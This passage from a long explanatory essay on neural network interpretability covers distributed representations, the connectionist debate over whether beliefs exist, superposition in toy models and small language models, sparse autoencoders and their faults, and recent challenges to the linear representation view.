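where accuracy is the number of positions the code can distinguish along a line of fixed length. On the board k is 2, so doubling the width of the regions doubles the accuracy, from 6 steps to 12. An edge in three-dimensional space takes about six numbers to describe, and there doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. With one neuron for each small region, a network would need 64 times as many neurons just to double its accuracy in six dimensions.

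The drawback of broad neurons is that the network confuses things that lie close together. For example, a pair of dots at (0.25, 1.25) and (1.25, 2.25), measured in centimetres from the bottom left corner, activates the same eight broad neurons as a pair at (0.25, 2.25) and (1.25, 1.25). The two pairs lie on opposite diagonals of the same small square. Each layer of broad neurons has a border between the dots in only one direction, so it registers two columns or two rows but never which column goes with which row. Narrow neurons can distinguish the pairs because the four dots fall into four different squares. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest that a neuron's region should be about as wide as the usual distance between things present at the same time.

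Coarse coding has another limit. Two neighbouring dots activate nearly the same neurons, so they have nearly the same effects on later layers. This is useful when neighbouring positions call for similar responses, as they usually do in space, but words that look alike, such as "cat" and "can", often have unrelated meanings.

### Words without word neurons

Hinton and colleagues used this harder case to test whether a network could connect spellings with meanings without a neuron for each word. In their scheme, each neuron in the middle layer responds to a set of words, such as those beginning with a certain letter. It then supports every element of meaning that belongs to any word in its set. A word activates several of these neurons, and the network selects only the elements that all of them support.

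Sometimes an element gets full support by accident. If each set has w words, each element belongs to a proportion p of all words, and a word activates u sets, the chance of this for any wrong element is

(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

If each set contains ten words, each element belongs to 5% of words, and five sets are active, the chance is about 0.7%. With ten active sets, it falls to about 0.005%. The neurons can therefore be quite unspecific as long as enough are active together.

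To test the idea, they trained a network with 30 neurons for letters, 20 in the middle layer and 30 for elements of meaning. It learned 20 three-letter words whose meanings were chosen at random, and eventually gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. The network had exactly enough middle neurons to give one to each word, but training produced a distributed code instead.

Removing one middle neuron usually caused a few more errors on several words, but the network didn't lose any word completely. In 10,000 tests with a neuron missing, it made 140 errors. If each word had its own neuron, removing one would have made the network lose one word in twenty, which would be about 500 errors in 10,000 tests if all words came up equally often. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network gave the exact meaning of a different word. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition caused by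 brain damage in which a person may read PEACH aloud as "apricot".

This result shows that a small network can work without word neurons and may learn to do so without being designed to. It doesn't show that large networks usually work this way. The meanings were random, so there were few regularities for single neurons to represent.

A concept can be spread across neurons that each have a meaning of their own. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues built a network with forty neurons for features of rooms, such as an oven or a bathtub. No neuron stood for "kitchen", but when the researchers held the oven neuron on, the network also activated its neurons for other things found in kitchens. That whole pattern served as the concept of a kitchen.

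### Concepts as a change of coordinates

If concepts are patterns, a network can be described in terms of its neurons or in terms of its concepts. In another chapter of the collection, *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, Paul Smolensky, another member of the group, asked how the two descriptions are related.

Suppose that each concept is a fixed pattern over a layer, that there are as many patterns as neurons, and that none of the patterns is a weighted sum of the others. Every state of the layer is then a mixture of the patterns in exactly one way:

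u = Pc

Here u lists the neurons' activations, the columns of P are the patterns, and c lists how strongly each concept is present. Switching from u to c changes only the axes used to describe the state.

In a linear network, each neuron's next activation is a weighted sum of the current ones, so u_next = Wu. Substituting Pc for u gives

c_next = (P⁻¹WP)c

This is the same kind of law, since each concept's next strength is a weighted sum of the current strengths of all the concepts, with the weights given by the matrix P⁻¹WP. A psychologist who knew nothing about neurons could give an exactly correct account by treating the concepts as units with their own connections.

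For example, suppose two neurons represent lightning as (1, 1) and thunder as (1, −1). At each step, the first neuron is set to half the sum of both activations, and the second to minus half the sum. Lightning then turns into (1, −1), which is thunder. Lightning at triple strength, (3, 3), turns into thunder at triple strength, (3, −3). At the level of concepts, thunder's next strength always equals lightning's current strength, and the two neurons implement this law together.

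The equivalence fails once the neurons are nonlinear. Suppose each activation is limited to values between −1 and 1. Lightning at normal strength still produces (1, −1). If a second flash of lightning arrives from outside at the same moment, it adds (1, 1), for a total of (2, 0). A linear network would keep this total, which represents lightning and thunder both at full strength. Here the first neuron stops at 1, so the state becomes (1, 0), which represents both at half strength. Thunder got the same input as before but is half as strong because the second flash arrived at the same time.

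Each neuron still just adds up its inputs and applies the limit, but the concepts no longer follow such a simple rule, because a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately mixes the concepts. In this example, the concepts' strengths, ignoring signs, can never add up to more than 1, so a strong value for lightning limits the value for thunder, although nothing in the weights makes one suppress the other. One can still describe any state in terms of concepts, but the rule for what happens next is then more complicated. The nonlinear function's separate action on each neuron is also why a transformer's MLP neurons form a privileged basis, while the axes of its residual stream in theory do not.

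### Exact laws below the level of concepts

Smolensky (1988), in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, turned this into a claim about the mind. He argued that the exact laws of thought apply to units and their activations, a level below concepts. In his view, laws stated in terms of concepts are approximations that work well in some situations and badly in others. He compared them with classical mechanics, which approximates quantum mechanics well for large objects.

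Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, accepts that a description in terms of concepts fits fairly well when people reason deliberately, following an explicit rule step by step. But he denies that such a description can be precise for intuitive processes, such as recognizing a face or understanding a sentence.

Smolensky expected only approximate laws partly because of nonlinearity and partly because the pattern for a concept varies with context. He illustrated the second reason with coffee. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee should leave the pattern for coffee, but the result will include features such as hot brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves something more like dry granules. The results are similar enough for a person to call them all "coffee",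 but no single pattern occurs every time. A law about "coffee" therefore covers a family of slightly different patterns with slightly different effects.

A later article by Smolensky distinguishes three levels of description: symbols, vectors and neurons. In his account, the vectors carry meaning, while the computing happens in the individual numbers, which have no meaning by themselves. This part of his view conflicts most directly with the idea that single neurons stand for concepts. If Cammarata is right that most neuron poles have one main function, the exact laws of a network concern things that people can name, and Smolensky's lower level is easier to interpret than he thought. This would not change the mathematics of either description.

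### From concepts to knowledge

Concepts are patterns of activation, but a network's knowledge has to be in its weights. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network with distributed representations that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training slightly adjusts the weights from all the neurons in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern includes many of the same neurons, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further adjustments weaken the link between liking onions and the neurons shared by all the ape patterns. The knowledge that chimpanzees like onions is then mostly in the weights from the neurons that set chimpanzees apart.

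They conclude that nobody can point to the place where such a network stores a particular memory. As some evidence, they added random noise to the weights of the middle neurons in their word network, which lowered its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained it with a few words left out. The network also got much better at the omitted words, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. That makes sense if all the words depend on the same weights, because repairing the weights for some words repairs them for the rest. If each word had its own neuron, the omitted words would have stayed damaged.

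### The argument against beliefs

The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory stores information this way, people have no beliefs. By folk psychology they mean the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Eliminativism is the claim that some kind of thing does not exist, which is what most people now think about witches.

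Their argument has four steps:

1. Folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items. Each has a content, a person can gain or lose it alone, and it can act while others stay idle.
2. In a network with widely distributed storage, every weight helps to store many propositions, so no stored proposition can act alone.
3. Nothing in such a network is therefore a belief.
4. If such networks turn out to be the best account of human memory, beliefs do not exist.

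They support the first step with two examples. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. When he infers that the butler is lying, he may be relying on what he knows about the hotel, the train, or both. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about which of these he relied on.

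For the second step they trained two small networks. Network A had 16 input neurons, four hidden neurons and one output neuron. It learned to classify 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Eight input neurons encoded the animal and the other eight encoded the property, each as a pattern of activity across its eight neurons. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, the network stores what it learned in 73 numbers: 64 weights into the hidden neurons, four weights out of them, and five biases.

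The network needed hidden neurons that responded to combinations of an animal and a property. If the inputs connected directly to the output, each animal and each property would contribute a fixed amount. "Dogs have fleas" and "Fish have scales" would both have to exceed the threshold for "true", while "Fish have fleas" and "Dogs have scales" would have to stay below it. This is impossible because both pairs of sentences contain the same two animals and the same two properties, so their totals would be equal.

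Network A also generalized. It correctly judged that cats have legs and that they don't have scales, though its training had included neither proposition.

Network B had the same design as network A and learned the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, whereas in a memory made of separate items, B would be A with one item added. Ramsey and colleagues found no part of B that stood for the extra proposition. They add that a network trained on a few more or fewer propositions would be different again. All these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no feature of their weights and neurons that a scientific law could refer to.

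The comparison is weaker than it looks. Two networks trained separately usually end up with different weights even if they learn exactly the same things, so the differences between A and B may have little to do with fish eggs. With only four hidden neurons, the networks also couldn't have given each proposition its own neuron, so the design ruled out the simplest kind of separate storage. And the networks only judged propositions and never inferred one from another, whereas Clouseau does, so they were a poor test of whether one belief can play a part in an inference while another does not.

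Ramsey and colleagues limit their argument to networks that spread stored information widely across the network, whose hidden neurons have no natural interpretation, and which are meant as models of thought and not just of the brain's hardware. They don't argue that such networks are correct models of people. They also concede that a hidden code with a separate part for each proposition would seriously undermine their case, though they think critics must give some reason to expect such a code.

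### Replies to the argument

Radu Bogdan rejects the first step. He thinks everyday talk of beliefs is a social practice for sharing and using information about other people, and that it doesn't imply any particular design inside the head. If so, no discovery about storage could conflict with it. But people do seem to assume that Clouseau's inference rested on one belief or the other, and that assumption seems to be at least partly about what went on inside him.

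In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan (1995) questions the fourth step. She points out that quantum physics doesn't include tables and chairs, but nobody concludes that they don't exist. A theory can fail to support our everyday categories without showing that nothing falls under them. Ramsey and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They accept that people sometimes keep believing that a thing exists but revise their other beliefs about it, as astronomers did with the planets, and they say that deciding between revision and elimination is a judgment call.

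The British philosopher Andy Clark rejects the third step, which infers that beliefs are not in the network because they are not among the weights. He argues that beliefs may appear only at a higher level of description. His main example was NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English. When its makers grouped the patterns in its hidden layer by similarity, vowels separated from consonants, and finer groups appeared within each. Networks that had started from different random weights showed much the same groups. So networks can have something in common that can't be seen in a list of their weights. Ramsey and colleagues had denied this of A and B. Stich called a later version of Clark's proposal clever but did not accept it.

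NETtalk's groups are better evidence for shared concepts than for beliefs. "Vowel" is a category, and having a category is not enough for believing something. Patterns of activation also disappear when the next input arrives, whereas a person may believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Ramsey and colleagues used this example to argue against the suggestion that a belief is a pattern of activation in the hidden units. Some critics answered that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that dispositions stored in the same weights cannot act separately.

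Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, deny the second step of the argument, that when the neurons and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else encoded in them must be active too. They present a model as a counterexample.

In a small example that makes the point plausible, two input neurons represent the butler's claim about the hotel as (1, 1) and his claim about the train as (1, −1). Two hidden neurons compute 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The hotel claim gives the hidden pattern (2, 1), the train claim gives (1, 2), and both together give (3, 3). An output neuron adds the two hidden activations, and a total of at least 3 indicates that the butler is lying.

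All the weights help with both inferences, but the hidden pattern still shows which inference took place. If both claims are present, subtracting (2, 1) removes the hotel claim's contribution and leaves (1, 2), so Clouseau still reaches his conclusion because of the train claim. He can also forget one fact without forgetting the other. Changing the hidden neurons to 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ and x₁ − x₂ makes the hotel claim produce (0, 0) without changing the response to the train claim. This changes all four weights but removes only one piece of knowledge. Widespread differences between two networks, like those between A and B, are therefore compatible with separate beliefs.

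Defenders of the argument can reply that anything able to act separately is not truly distributed. In this example, though, no neuron or weight belongs to one belief alone. Only a direction in the space of hidden activations is separate. Researchers now look for such directions in large networks by training a rotation of the axes. The remaining disagreement is over whether a direction counts as a part.

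The example works neatly because it has as many hidden neurons as pieces of knowledge, two of each. Network A had 16 propositions but only four hidden neurons, and a four-dimensional space has room for at most four directions at right angles to one another.

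## The view that concepts are directions, more numerous than neurons

A layer can hold more directions than it has dimensions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. Many researchers came to think that large networks do this, and that a concept is usually one of these directions rather than a neuron. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this a central idea of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internals produce its outputs.

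The view makes two claims, and a network could satisfy the first without the second. The first is that each feature has a fixed direction in a layer's activations. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the directions, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the strengths of the features on a given input, the activations are

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

A feature at double strength adds twice the same vector, and two features that occur together add their two vectors. Smolensky's formula u = Pc has the same form. The usual example comes from older models that assign a vector to each word, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen".

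The second claim, called superposition, is that a layer has more of these directions than dimensions. Smolensky assumed that there were as many patterns as neurons, so a change of axes could always separate them. Under superposition, no change of axes can give every direction its own axis.

Concepts can outnumber neurons and still have nearly perpendicular directions if the space has many dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. But two directions chosen at random typically meet at about 88 degrees, with a dot product of about 0.03, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The number of directions that can all be perpendicular to one another within a given tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

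### Three colours in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested in 2022 whether training really produces such packing. They used networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. Each network compresses n features into a smaller number m of dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, and each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, giving one value per feature. Together the two equations give x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

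The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses red, green and blue as the features and places them 120 degrees apart, as far from one another as three directions in a plane can be. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), rounded to two decimals. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. With b at zero, the model gives the following results.

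| Colours present | Activations h | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, and green at 0.2 | (0.9, 0.17) | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers a single colour exactly, because ReLU sets the other two readings, which are negative, to zero. When two colours are present at full strength, the model recovers each at half strength, since each lowers the reading of the other. A faint green next to a full red disappears, and so does white, which contains all three colours.

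The first coordinate of h is 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. The second is 0 for red, 0.87 for green and −0.87 for blue. Someone who studied the coordinates one at a time would find that the first separates red from the other two colours and the second contrasts green with blue. Neither coordinate stands for a single colour, although the layer has a direction for each colour.

The half-strength result comes from the simple readout, not from a loss of information. If at most two colours can be present, only red and green at full strength produce (0.5, 0.87), so a better readout could recover both colours. With three colours present, information is lost. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red, with red at one third, has the same activations as a salmon colour with red at 1 and green and blue at two thirds.

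### Why rare features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues didn't place the directions by hand. They let training choose W and b. In their data, each feature was 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimized the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over inputs and features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error on an important feature therefore counts for more.

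One of their models had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the model gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other 15. As the features became rarer, it began to represent more than five. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without the final ReLU never represented more than five features, however rare they were.

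ReLU matters because it removes negative errors. When only red is present, the reading for green is −0.5, which ReLU changes to the correct answer, 0. In a linear model, the −0.5 would remain. A slightly negative bias b can also push small positive errors below zero, so that ReLU removes them.

Sparsity matters because sharing dimensions causes errors only when several features are active together. If each colour is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs. Giving two colours their own dimensions and ignoring the third would cause errors on 5% of inputs. If each colour is present half of the time, two or more occur together on half of all inputs, which makes sharing much less attractive.

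The change from ignoring a feature to packing it in is sudden. Suppose that a model has one dimension for two features, the first with importance 1 and the second with importance I, and that each is active with probability p = 1 − S. If the model ignores the second feature and always guesses its average value, the expected loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the features in opposite directions with no bias, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. The two losses are equal at

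p = 4I/(5I + 2)

If the features are equally important, sharing is better when p is below about 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important, that threshold drops to 0.16. At the threshold, the best weight for the second feature jumps straight from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning into ice, and they found similar jumps in the models they trained.

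They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. In the colour example each feature gets two thirds, and in an opposite pair each gets half. When they trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, most features clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They suspected that this neat geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model.

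One reason for that suspicion is that real features aren't independent. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear in the same pictures. Prieto and colleagues object that most work on superposition has assumed rare, uncorrelated features. Elhage and colleagues did test some correlated features. Their models placed features that occur together at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions.

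These results complicate Cammarata's case against superposition, which relies on the assumption that superposition would make the combinations of features in a neuron nearly arbitrary. In the toy model, the combinations depend on which features occur together. When there isn't enough room to keep related features apart, they can end up side by side, so a neuron that responds to related things isn't strong evidence against superposition.

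### Neurons in the toy model

The middle layer of this model, h = Wx, has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are not a privileged basis. They resemble the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream more than its neurons. The colour example therefore doesn't yet explain polysemantic neurons.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a version with neurons, in which h = ReLU(Wx). With ten features and five neurons, the features now lined up with the neurons. Neurons represented one feature each when features were common and several when features were rare. At intermediate frequencies, the same model had both kinds of neuron.

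They acknowledge that in this version the model only has to copy its input, so the ReLU in the middle gets in the way and the model bypasses it where possible. They then tried a task that requires the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of each feature. A network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They gave a model 40 neurons and 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron still handled a single feature, but when they were rare, the model computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

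In one arrangement it learned, a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, and sends its activation to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. If B is −1 and A is absent, the neuron's activation is 0.5. The output for B is then 1, which is correct, and the output for A is wrong by only 0.25. If A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2. The output for A is correct, but the output for B is 4 instead of 0. A second neuron detects A and pushes the output for B below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to 0.

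Many neurons in this model had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. If a researcher looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most, it would seem to respond to one thing. Elhage and colleagues note that people had found the same pattern in language models. Goodfire's accurate descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6 are therefore compatible with superposition, because a short description can fit a neuron's strong activations well even if superposition is responsible for the weak ones.

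### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

These experiments show that rare features can make neurons polysemantic. Neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons, even in a layer that represents no more features than it has dimensions.

The features may not line up with the neurons, as in the rotated code for cats and cars. This may be useful. To multiply two numbers x and y, for example, a network can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Some of its neurons would then respond to x + y and others to x − y. If someone varied x and y separately, every one of these neurons would respond to both, even though there are only two quantities to represent and two dimensions to represent them in.

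A network may also represent a feature nonlinearly, so that no fixed direction corresponds to it. In InceptionV1, multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant can change what later layers detect in an image, as well as how strongly they detect it.

In the most extreme case, a network might memorize its inputs with a code whose parts have no meaning, like numbering sixteen coloured shapes in binary. Mathematicians have constructed extreme versions of such codes, but training is unlikely to produce them because they require extremely large or small weights.

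*Towards Monosemanticity* reports a further cause of polysemanticity, which the researchers discovered when they tried to build language models without superposition. They forced activations to be sparse. In some cases they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which made superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Anthropic's researchers explain why a neuron may be polysemantic, or respond to several features, using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts correctly after A but has to guess among three words otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.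 The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss because it splits the cases more evenly. The researchers concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned to separating the features after training.

### How much interference a layer can tolerate

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved limits on how many features can be active at once before a readout like the toy model's fails. They simplify the problem by treating each feature as either on or off and asking only whether the readout identifies the ones that are on.

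The limits depend on whether the errors cancel. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, each active feature typically changes the reading of another by about 0.03, up or down. If 100 features chosen at random are active, many of these changes cancel, and the total is around 0.3. It is then still easy to tell an active feature, with a reading near 1, from an inactive one, with a reading near 0. If all 100 changes go in the same direction, the total is about 3 and the readout fails.

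The proof guarantees success with high probability for up to the order of d/log n active features, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of features, if the features are chosen at random and the directions are well spread. If the readout has to work for every combination of active features, the limit is only of the order of √d. For example, in one arrangement of 50 features in 25 dimensions, every pair has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. The readout can identify any three active features, but no bias makes it work for every set of four. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show a set of six that it identifies correctly.

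These theorems establish how much a layer could hold, but not how much of that capacity trained networks use. They also assume either that features are active independently or that the worst combination of features occurs, whereas real text is somewhere in between.

### Interference in a trained language model

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic identified the effects of such packing in a language model trained on ordinary text (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Their transformer has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Each token adds a vector to the stream, and the model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of the candidate's own vector with the stream. Multiplying the two sets of vectors gives a direct connection from every token to every possible next token. The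 researchers call these products virtual weights because the model doesn't store them separately.

With 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions, the model can't set all these connections independently. Some will be large only because the vectors have to overlap. The researchers call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes predictions worse whenever it affects them, but it rarely has much effect because other parts of the model give "utions" a low score.

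To find such connections systematically, Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when it is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Among the connections from "IN", the one to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones. The one to "E" was the second most effective, and the top few all led to plausible endings in capitals.

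They then extended the analysis to the whole model, which required about 331 million virtual weights for a network with 2.9 million parameters. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.33. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

This is fairly direct evidence for superposition in a residual stream. The "utions" example doesn't depend on anyone's choice of features, since its endpoints are tokens. But it comes from a very small model, in which 16 tokens share each dimension, and it is only weak evidence about whether MLP neurons are in superposition. To include the MLP layer, Turner and colleagues had to replace it with a learned approximation, and some of that approximation's units were polysemantic.

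Removing interference also simplified the model less than the researchers had hoped. Nearly half of a random sample of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take only about 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about eight million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser description.

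### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber dimensions, researchers have to find the directions before they can study them. The toy model's features were known in advance, but those of a language model aren't. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is a vector of activations from the network under study. The first line turns it into a much longer list f of feature strengths, of which most should be zero. The second line rebuilds the activations by adding up directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength. These directions make up the dictionary. Training minimizes

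‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which leads the autoencoder to rebuild each activation vector from only a few features. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty tiny by using long directions and small strengths. λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

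Recovering features from a network's activations would be impossible without assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. A vector with 512 entries can be written as a weighted sum of 4,096 directions in infinitely many ways, and looking for a sum that uses only a few of those directions narrows the possibilities.

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method in 2023 to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method because a more powerful algorithm might recover information from the activations that the transformer could not use, whereas an autoencoder computes its features much as an MLP layer does.

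They judged the dictionary's features more monosemantic than the neurons. One neuron in the model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, but they argued that a typical feature was interpretable. They also described several features that had specific effects on the output but matched no single neuron. This result did much to establish dictionaries as the standard alternative to neurons. However, the model was very small, and Arora and colleagues have since found that the MLP neurons of a much larger model are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

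### Faults in the dictionaries

A dictionary's features depend on how many the researcher asks for. When the dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for text in capitals, for example, might split this way. This makes it hard to say how many features a layer has. Defenders can reply that broad and narrow features may both be real, just as people have concepts for both animals and dogs. But then a dictionary is one of several possible descriptions of a layer, not the complete list of its parts.

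The sparsity penalty can also distort features, in an effect called absorption. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions a for "animal" and s for "snake", and a text about snakes activates both at strength 1. An accurate dictionary would use two features, with a total penalty of 2λ. A dictionary could instead reconstruct the same activations with one feature along (a + s)/√2, at a strength of about 1.41 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Since every snake is an animal, merging "animal" into the snake feature adds no reconstruction error. The "animal" feature then stays at zero for snakes but is active for dogs and horses.

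Someone who examined the texts that activate this "animal" feature would see only animals and might trust it as a detector, even though it misses every snake. A smaller λ reduces the advantage of merging but makes the dictionary less sparse, and merging still gives the lower loss.

Two autoencoders that start from different random weights can also learn partly different dictionaries from the same activations. This shouldn't happen if dictionaries simply uncover a network's parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* left open whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description. It did report that similar features appear in different models, and took this as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. Both findings could be true if some features recur reliably and others depend on the run. In that case, there is less reason to trust a feature that appears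 in only one dictionary.

### Directions that do not behave linearly

These could all be faults of autoencoders, and concepts could still be directions that a better method would find. Other results challenge the view's first claim, that each feature has a single direction.

Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a two-dimensional ring, with each day about 51 degrees from the next. No single direction stands for "day of the week", though weighted sums can still pick out the individual days. A dictionary might represent the ring as seven separate features, which would hide the order of the days. Ivanitskiy and colleagues accept that some features have a more complicated shape than a line, but note that sparse methods can still find local structure or features with several dimensions.

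In November 2026, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raised a more serious challenge. Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, tested two principles that Chris Olah had set out in 2024: that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector, and that features combine by addition. Hewitt used a program that adjusts a vector step by step until adding it to a language model's activations produces a desired kind of response.

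In his first experiment, adding one direction at four different strengths steered a model towards four different tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. If a vector's length only expressed intensity, a longer vector should have produced more of the same effect. In the second experiment, he found two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

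The likely reason is that many nonlinear layers come after the point where he added the vectors, so a longer vector can push different neurons past their thresholds and have a different effect. A defender of the view that concepts are directions can answer that the view concerns the vectors a model actually uses, and that the model may never produce anything like these vectors by itself, because the search was designed to find ones with strange effects.

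Hewitt anticipates and rejects this objection. He sees no reason to consider vectors from autoencoders, or averages of activations, more natural than his own, and points out that vectors found by his kind of search are better at steering. He invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it in a way that excludes his examples. One possible definition would count only vectors that ordinary text produces in the model, at the strengths it produces. Until someone shows that features that fit this definition scale and add, his results weaken the first claim as a general rule.

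He does not say that every direction behaves like this, and he accepts that models contain a surprising amount of linear structure. He advises people who have tested a steering vector at one strength not to assume that another strength will produce a weaker or stronger version of the same effect, or that the vector can be safely combined with a second one.

### Where the packing happens

The second claim, that features outnumber dimensions, may be true of only some parts of a transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

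She gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression. The work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. And a method that splits a network's weights into components yielded fewer active ones in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The second reason is easy to support, since the neurons in all the layers together far outnumber the dimensions of the stream they share. The toy model and the study of "utions" also fit her view, since both show superposition in a space that has no nonlinearity of its own.

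The absolute-value experiment seems to be evidence against her view, because its ReLU neurons computed with more features than there were neurons. But it had a final ReLU on each output, which removed many errors at once. A transformer's MLP layer adds its results to the residual stream without such a filter, so its errors mix with those already in the stream. The experiment shows that neurons can be in superposition under favourable conditions. The best-known example of this superposition in a real network was the circuit from cars to dogs, which Cammarata now interprets differently.

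Her fourth reason relies on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026). If MLP layers packed in many more functions than they have neurons, a method that separates those functions should find more components than neurons. However, a method that overlooked components used on very few inputs would undercount them, and rare features are the ones that superposition should pack together.

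If Linsefors is right, polysemantic MLP neurons must have some other cause, such as features that don't line up with the neurons. Her view would also mean that features could outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream without outnumbering the neurons, though the two claims are easy to confuse. A 50-layer model of the usual proportions has 200 neurons for each dimension of its residual stream. Even if the stream held 50 times as many features as it has dimensions, the model would still have four neurons for every feature.

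## The view that the right parts are found by causal role

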